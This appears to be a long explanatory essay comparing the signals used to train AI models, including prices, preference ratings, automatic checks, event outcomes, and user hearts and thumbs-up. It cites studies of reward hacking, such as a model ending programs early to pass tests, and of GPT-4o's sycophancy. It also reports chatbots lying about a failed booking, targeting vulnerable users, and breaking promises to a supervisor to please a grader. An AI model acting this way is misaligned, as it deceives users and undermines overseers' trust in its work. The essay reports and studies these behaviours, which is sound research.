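Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, that did happen. They checked the price of the most heavily traded contract on each event a day before the first news report of it. For 193 of the events, a contract was trading by then, and 56% of those contracts were priced at 50 cents or more. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew in advance, the figure was 100%. They also combined contracts with different deadlines into a single forecast of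 the date. By their measure, only about an eighth of the information in these prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would.

Polymarket has reported that a month before the result, its prices are on the right side of 50 cents 90.4% of the time. That is little evidence of how well the prices predict events that do happen, because 74% of its yes-or-no contracts settle as "no", and each of those counts as a success if its price is below 50 cents.

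The 56% figure has the opposite limitation, because it leaves out events that traders expected but that didn't happen. It measures how much warning the prices gave, which can be small even when the prices are well calibrated. Military strikes are often secret, so there may have been little public information for prices to reflect.

Combining prices across deadlines gives more reliable warnings of events in the next seven days. If any probability of at least 50% counts as a warning, 44.5% of the warnings from the combined prices came true, compared with 24.1% of those from a single contract. However, the combined prices gave warnings for only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract. Which method is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed event would do the reader more harm.

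### When officials act on the price

The navigation app in an earlier example made its own prediction wrong by sending drivers down the fastest route. Officials can similarly make a price's prediction wrong by using the price to decide whether to step in. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed this problem in 2010.

Suppose a regulator wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than £50 without help, and a rescue adds £20 to the value of a share. Traders know how healthy each bank is, but the regulator sees only share prices. If the regulator made the right decision every time, two very different banks would have the same price:

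| Worth of a share without help | Rescue? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| £45 | Yes | £65 |
| £65 | No | £65 |

A regulator who sees a price of £65 can't tell whether the bank is healthy or is weak and expected to be rescued. If the regulator never rescues a bank at that price, shares in the weak bank should fall to £45. But a price of £45 would prompt a rescue, so traders would pay £65, and at £65 no rescue comes. No price for the weak bank is consistent with what the regulator will do. If the regulator instead rescues every bank priced at £65, the healthy bank has no consistent price, because an expected rescue would raise its price to £85, and at £85 the regulator would not rescue it.

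The traders in this example already know everything the regulator wants to know, so better-informed traders wouldn't help. Bond and his co-authors found that the regulator can learn more from prices if it has some information of its own. Suppose the regulator inspects the bank and estimates that a share would be worth between £38 and £48 without a rescue. The market price is consistent with two values, £45 and £65. Only £45 is within the regulator's range, so the regulator knows that the bank needs a rescue.

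## How do the training signals of AI models compare with clicks and prices?

The regulator in the last example needed separate information to interpret a share price. AI developers also have sources of feedback besides clicks and prices. A language model usually learns first from human-written text, then from people's choices between answers, automatic checks and, in some recent work, the outcomes of real events.

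### Predicting the next word

Training starts with a huge collection of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln(p), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

Pretraining scores a language model's predictions against text written by people who have nothing at stake in the model's answers. Feedback is immediate and costs almost nothing per word because the text already exists. But it rewards the model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

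Suppose "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" in 80% of texts and, wrongly, with "Sydney" in 20%. A model that assigns the two cities those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.50. A model that assigns them 95% and 5% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 0.64, so training favours the first model.

The essay *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* points out that the next word in a training text is sometimes a typo, so a model can be penalised for an excellent prediction. Typos are mostly noise, but popular misconceptions bias the training text, and adding more text of the same kind doesn't remove that bias. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly, and found that larger models were generally less truthful. They had chosen some of the questions because a large model failed them, which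 probably exaggerated the effect. Context can reduce the problem, since a model can learn that encyclopaedias get capital cities right more often than forum posts do.

### Choosing between two answers

A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. To get helpful answers, developers pay people to compare pairs of answers. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that recognising the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. Some forms let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers often keep only which answer they preferred.

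They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73%. If raters actually choose A 80% of the time, training widens the gap between the scores from 1 towards ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

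In RLHF, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those the raters compared. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this problem in 2022, using one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

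The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so it can't distinguish two true answers from two false ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative. Raters sometimes choose the worse answer. If 60% of them prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the false answer's score should be ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

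Raters also tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user (sycophancy), and they can give too much weight to an answer's opening. They usually lose nothing if an answer they chose turns out to be false.

This feedback is slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers may discard much of the early data, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The comparisons also go out of date, because they work best when the answers being compared come from the current model or a closely related one.

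### Checking the answer automatically

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater by comparing a final number with the known solution, running code against tests, or checking a proof line by line. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward. Each check takes seconds or minutes and costs little, though writing good problems and tests can be expensive.

In a common training method, the model answers the same question many times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives an example with 32 answers, one of them correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is about 0.03. The correct answer scores about 0.97 above that, so training strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to it. If all 32 answers are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns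 nothing from them. Similarly, a recommender can't learn from clicks that an item is good if it never shows that item.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how powerful this kind of training could be. It took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage because it had found that a model under heavy training could exploit a reward model's errors. Its main R1 model combined this training with written examples and human preferences. By October 2025, according to Levy, similar work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced models that matched the best human experts in mathematics and coding.

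Verifiable rewards are only as reliable as the check that produces them. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3] and [5, 6, 7]. A program that calculates the mean passes both tests, but for [1, 2, 9] it gives 4 instead of 2. A model may also learn to bypass the test. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to end its program early in a way that the scoring system counted as passing.

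A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. A guess is rarely right when the answer is a three-digit number, but it is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. Proof checkers largely avoid this problem because they check every step, but they don't check whether the statement proved is the one its author intended.

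Many tasks have no complete check. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is good.

### Waiting for the event

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) extended verifiable rewards to questions that will only be answered later, such as whether a merger will go through. The model forecasts a probability from news published before a certain date, and a separate model reads later news to establish what happened. The reward depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so the method needs no human raters.

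After training on 5,120 generated questions, the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training scored 0.211. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of training data, but the test questions did not come from the company.

Waiting for new events would take weeks or months, so developers use past events that happened after the model's training data ends, as *OpenForecaster* explains. They also have to keep later news out of the material the model reads. Automatically generated questions aren't always useful. In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from news made forecasts worse, while training on a carefully selected set improved them.

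An event's outcome is an impartial check on a forecast and can't be swayed by flattery, but a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning. For example, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by AI systems to answer 30 Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors, such as overstated evidence, were right about as often as attempts without them, though thirty questions are too few to show that errors do no harm.

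They therefore rewarded the research instead of the result. A second language model graded the forecaster's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, without access to the outcomes. Invented facts and other serious errors received the lowest reward. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better of two versions reduced the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for human forecasters. Most of that gain came before the graded training, from a better system of notes and from imitating examples. On another test, ForecastBench, the graded training had a larger effect, reducing the score from 0.192 to 0.151.

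This feedback comes sooner than outcomes, and it can penalise a lucky guess. But the grader can only judge whether the research looks sound, so the method reintroduces a weakness of human ratings.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | Who judges | What the judge can lose | Speed | Cost | Typical bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Whoever wrote the text | Nothing in training | Immediate | Almost nothing per word | Common mistakes in text | Fairly hard for the model, but outsiders can plant text |
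| Paired preferences | Paid raters | Usually nothing if the answer is false | Days to weeks | High | Length, style, agreement | Fairly easy, by sounding good |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | Nothing | Seconds to minutes | Low per check, but good tests can be expensive | Whatever the check leaves out | Easy with weak tests, hard with a proof checker |
| Event outcomes | The event | Nothing | Days to months | Low per answer, apart from the wait | None on average if recorded correctly, but very noisy | Hard, unless someone can change the event or its record |
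| Clicks | Users | A few seconds | Seconds | Almost nothing | Position, popularity, catchy headlines | Easy |
| Prices | Traders | Money | Seconds | Low to read, but research costs traders money | Shared errors, short horizons | Depends on the size of the market |

Raters compare the answers a developer gives them, whereas users choose from what a ranking shows them and mostly ignore the rest. A developer can remove much of the position bias by randomising the order of the answers, and can fill gaps in the data by collecting ratings on rare questions. However, raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, as the editors did with the search for "adobe".

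Traders lose money and influence when they are wrong, but raters who often choose false answers keep their pay and influence unless the developer tests them on questions with known answers. Traders can also profit by predicting what others will believe next week, while most raters have no reason to predict other people's beliefs. Paying raters to agree with one another would give them a reason, as in Keynes's newspaper competition, where entrants won by picking the faces that most other entrants picked.

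Automatic checks don't measure appeal, so a wrong number fails however charming its explanation. This is a great advantage when the check covers everything that matters. When it doesn't, as with the goldfish poem, a human reader may notice failures that the check misses.

### Should a forecaster learn from prices or outcomes?

Suppose developers are training a model to forecast an event whose true probability is 70%, and a prediction market prices it at 62 cents. They could reward the model for matching the price or for predicting the outcome.

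The outcome is either 0 or 1, so a single one is a very poor estimate of 0.70. But outcomes are right on average, and their noise shrinks as the model sees more comparable questions. With n of them, the expected squared error of the average outcome is:

0.70 × 0.30/n = 0.21/n

The price is 0.08 too low. If it is off by the same amount on every comparable question, its average squared error stays at 0.08² = 0.0064 regardless of the number of questions.

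| Comparable questions | Squared error, outcomes | Squared error, price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0064 |
| 33 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0064 |

With fewer than about 33 comparable questions, the price is a better training signal than outcomes. In general, outcomes become better once the number of questions exceeds the variance of one outcome divided by the square of the price's bias, so halving the bias quadruples the number required.

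The crossover can therefore vary widely between subjects. Le estimates that political events priced at 70 cents on Kalshi a few days ahead had about an 83% chance of happening. With a gap that large, outcomes would become a better training signal than prices after about nine comparable questions. For sports events at the same price 12 to 24 hours ahead, the estimated chance was about 71%, and the crossover would take around 2,600 questions.

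*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached the same general conclusion in a simulation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the choice as trading "variance for bias". The hard part in practice is deciding which questions are comparable. Ten thousand questions about elections, share prices and football may include only a few from which the model can learn much about a particular ceasefire.

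Levy tested the effect of noisy outcomes using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded a small model for being close to the right answer. Another randomly replaced the right answer with 100 or 0, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. After 512 examples, the model trained on right answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the model trained on noisy outcomes got about 65%. A model rewarded only for correct formatting got about 67.5%. At this small scale, training on noisy outcomes seems to have been no better than rewarding formatting alone.

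Levy then trained small models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions. The models' predictions were closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This shows that the small models learned to predict prices, but not that they forecast events more accurately. A separate attempt to train on outcomes failed, and the models settled on 50% for every question.

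A flaw in the training method may have contributed to that failure. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 70% and 100%, for an event whose true chance is 70%:

- If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0, so the 100% forecast is better by 0.09.
- If it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 1, so the 70% forecast is better by 0.51.

On average, the 70% forecast does better because the 100% forecast is penalized so heavily when it is wrong. But the standard method divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. With two forecasts, this makes the gap between their rewards the same size whether the 100% forecast is right or wrong. The 100% forecast gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence.

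*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. With the division, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division and said that doing so weakened the thesis's results on outcomes.

Outcomes work well as a training signal with a better method and more questions. Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones. By combining seven of its forecasts for each question, they reduced its Brier score on 1,265 later questions from 0.215 to 0.190. That was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1, but still far from the market price's 0.151.

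Later models have also improved through training on outcomes. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training an open model on about 10,000 past questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it about level with the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points. A smaller example, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, used 1,024 training questions and hid the market prices from the model. The model's Brier score on later questions improved from 0.200 to 0.171.

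*We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* describes a switch from training on prices to training on outcomes. Training on prices had been more stable and brought fast improvement on heavily traded questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to other questions. The article's explanation is that popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of working one out. This explanation is plausible but untested. The switch also came with better research tools, which could account for part of the later improvement.

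None of these experiments measured the crossover directly, because none trained one version of a model on prices and another on outcomes for the same real events, then scored both against outcomes. Their results still fit the calculation, since prices were more useful in small experiments and outcomes worked well with thousands of questions.

Developers can combine prices and outcomes in one training signal. In the example with 33 questions, the average of the price and the outcome rate has an expected squared error of 0.0032, half that of either alone. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system that also combined the two. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the system counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct.

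*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha et al., 2026) describes a system trained with both outcomes and market-implied probabilities to forecast whether mergers would succeed. On 404 later deals, with good and bad outcomes for shareholders weighted equally, the system had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.199 for the market-implied probabilities (lower is better). The researchers inferred these probabilities by estimating what the shares would be worth if a deal failed, so some of the market's apparent error may come from that estimate. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of combining the two signals.

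The same reasoning applies to choosing between cheap, biased ratings and expensive, unbiased ones. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot's medical answers are correct, and the true figure is 50%. Lay raters cost $1 an answer and overestimate the figure by five percentage points on average, while physicians cost $50 an answer and have no bias.

| Budget | Typical error, lay raters | Typical error, physicians |
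|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5.5 points | 15.8 points |
| $5,000 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| $50,000 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |

Lay raters are the better choice for a small budget, but spending more on them soon stops helping. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found cases in language model training where mixing cheap and expensive labels was better value than using either alone. One way to combine lay and physician ratings is to have physicians grade a sample of the answers that lay raters have already judged, then use the differences to correct the other lay ratings. The physicians would need to keep grading new samples, because a chatbot trained on the lay ratings may learn to write false answers that lay raters find more convincing.

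## What happens when AI models are trained on user approval and engagement?

Chatbot developers can collect feedback from users as well as from paid raters. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, send a heart, or keep talking. These signals are nearly free and come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help, but like paid ratings, they can reward agreement over truth.

### The GPT-4o update

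On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

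OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed the model's memory of past chats, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Adding a new reward signal can do harm by diluting the others. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down data scores flattery 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs data has 20% of the weight, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If it has 40%, flattery scores higher, by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

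These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believed that something similar had happened. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reported no test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

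OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, though none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly tested the model on the signal it had just been trained on. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will pass such a test no matter how many users take part.

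OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over personality or honesty problems, even if the only evidence is its testers' judgment. Its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help with flattery that users tire of, but it would help less with false beliefs they never recognize as false.

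### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people left on messages from Meta's chatbot as feedback. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart. The researchers chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and this link was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up.

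They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
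| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model version trained with the most weight on hearts started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, sometimes in several replies in a row. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a farewell tends to come at the end of a pleasant chat but saying it early doesn't make the chat pleasant.

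However, farewells explain little of the 28% gain. If every extra "bye" message drew hearts at twice the average rate, the overall rate would rise by only about 2%. More of the gain probably came from the cheerful tone the researchers noticed throughout the replies.

The heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. But it predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how the score behaves when a chatbot is trained to maximise it.

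### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's largest published experiment concerns chatbots that people use for company and entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among active users.

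After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested eight new versions in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

Version 12 was the exception. When users got it, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's. For version 12 this win rate was 70.7% on conversations from users, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's own testers. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that received high but unreliable scores from the reward model.

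The team then adopted a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed below the ceiling, and engagement rose again. The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but the exact figure is based mainly on one failure, and the team also made other changes, such as cutting back on emojis, which had spiked in versions 11 and 12.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. They decided not to optimise these predictions directly, because they found four biases:

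- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours wordy answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others. A model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
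- Reactions depend on how earlier messages went as well as on the latest one.

A reply can earn approval because of where it comes in the conversation, an effect that resembles position bias in search. The team ended up using the predictions only as extra scores when choosing which candidate replies to train on.

The 65% ceiling protects engagement, but longer conversations may not be better for users, just as longer sessions on a feed may not be. Some changes probably did benefit users. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, and needless refusals on user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across all versions. Performance outside the product's main purpose also suffered. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general model it was based on.

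### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. They consider an idealised form of RLHF, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If r is an answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, training changes the answer's probability to:

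new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr))

The average is over the original model's answers. Now let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 for the rest. After training, the share of answers with that behaviour is the average of g × e^(βr) divided by the average of e^(βr). Subtracting the original share gives the theorem:

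change in share = covariance of g and e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr))

Since the denominator is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. Set the score of a correction to 0. At a pressure of 1, e^(βr) is 1.65 for agreement and 1 for correction, so:

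- the average is 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.19
- the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136
- the change is 0.136/1.19 = 0.11, which takes agreement from 30% to 41%.

More pressure takes it further:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer agreement about 62% of the time. Training can therefore make the model agree almost always, even when raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed in only 1% of its answers, a pressure of 4 would raise that to just 7%.

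Average scores can be misleading when pressure is high. Suppose every correction scores 0.2, and agreeing answers score 0 except for the most charming tenth, which score 1. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, 0.1. Training at a pressure of 1 slightly reduces agreement, from 30% to 29%, but at a pressure of 4 it favors the charming answers enough to raise agreement to 55%. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

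Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

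They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This fits the theory and shows that optimisation can make a model more truthful when the reward favours correction.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is:

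penalty = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) for agreeing answers / average e^(βr) for corrections)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with the table, the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure, which cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps the rate at 30%. In the example with the charming answers, the penalty is zero at a pressure of 1 and about 0.26 at a pressure of 4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent a rise in sycophancy, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least.

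The method works only if training can identify which of the user's beliefs are false, which is often the hard part. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model could learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the evidence against it. Even a perfect penalty only returns agreement to its original 30%. The researchers haven't tested their minimal correction in a full training run, although earlier work found that a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose the best of several answers.

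### Do raters prefer agreement?

Agreement isn't always a fault, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them, in three public collections of human preferences:

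| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But the collections differed sharply when agreement was inappropriate. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

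A weak preference can still matter under heavy optimisation. When one of two Chatbot Arena answers agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the worked example. But the 59% includes many cases where agreeing was correct, and the study did not train models on these data.

Replacing people with an AI judge may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on 20 such sets of instructions, one at a time. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values.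 The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points, with an average of 7. The profiles were synthetic, so real chatbot memory could have a different effect. Still, this result makes memory a more plausible contributor to the GPT-4o problem than OpenAI's evidence did at the time.

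### The cost of a warm tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, give reason to doubt that a developer can use hearts to train tone without affecting accuracy, even if hearts mostly reward tone and other signals are used for accuracy. They rewrote chatbots' replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results.

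The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without any personal remarks.

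Two controls suggest that the warmth itself was responsible. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the change in their errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

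This training used no user feedback, but its results show that rewarding warmth could make a model less accurate even if nobody ever rewarded a false answer. A warm model might still be reliable if its training also rewarded accuracy, which none of this training did.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad feedback when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

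The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges. It learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. A random sample of 100 conversations would have included about two with these vulnerable users.

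The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people do. More generally, it found that training can teach a model to target a few people with harmful behaviour, which would be hard to detect from average approval. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

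### Pleasing the grader

Since users can be flattered, a developer might prefer to train a model on automatic checks, but the model may then learn to aim for whatever the checks reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

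A model that pursues a high score behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic code grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished by any means.

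Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law, though the trend was weak or mixed on some tests. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

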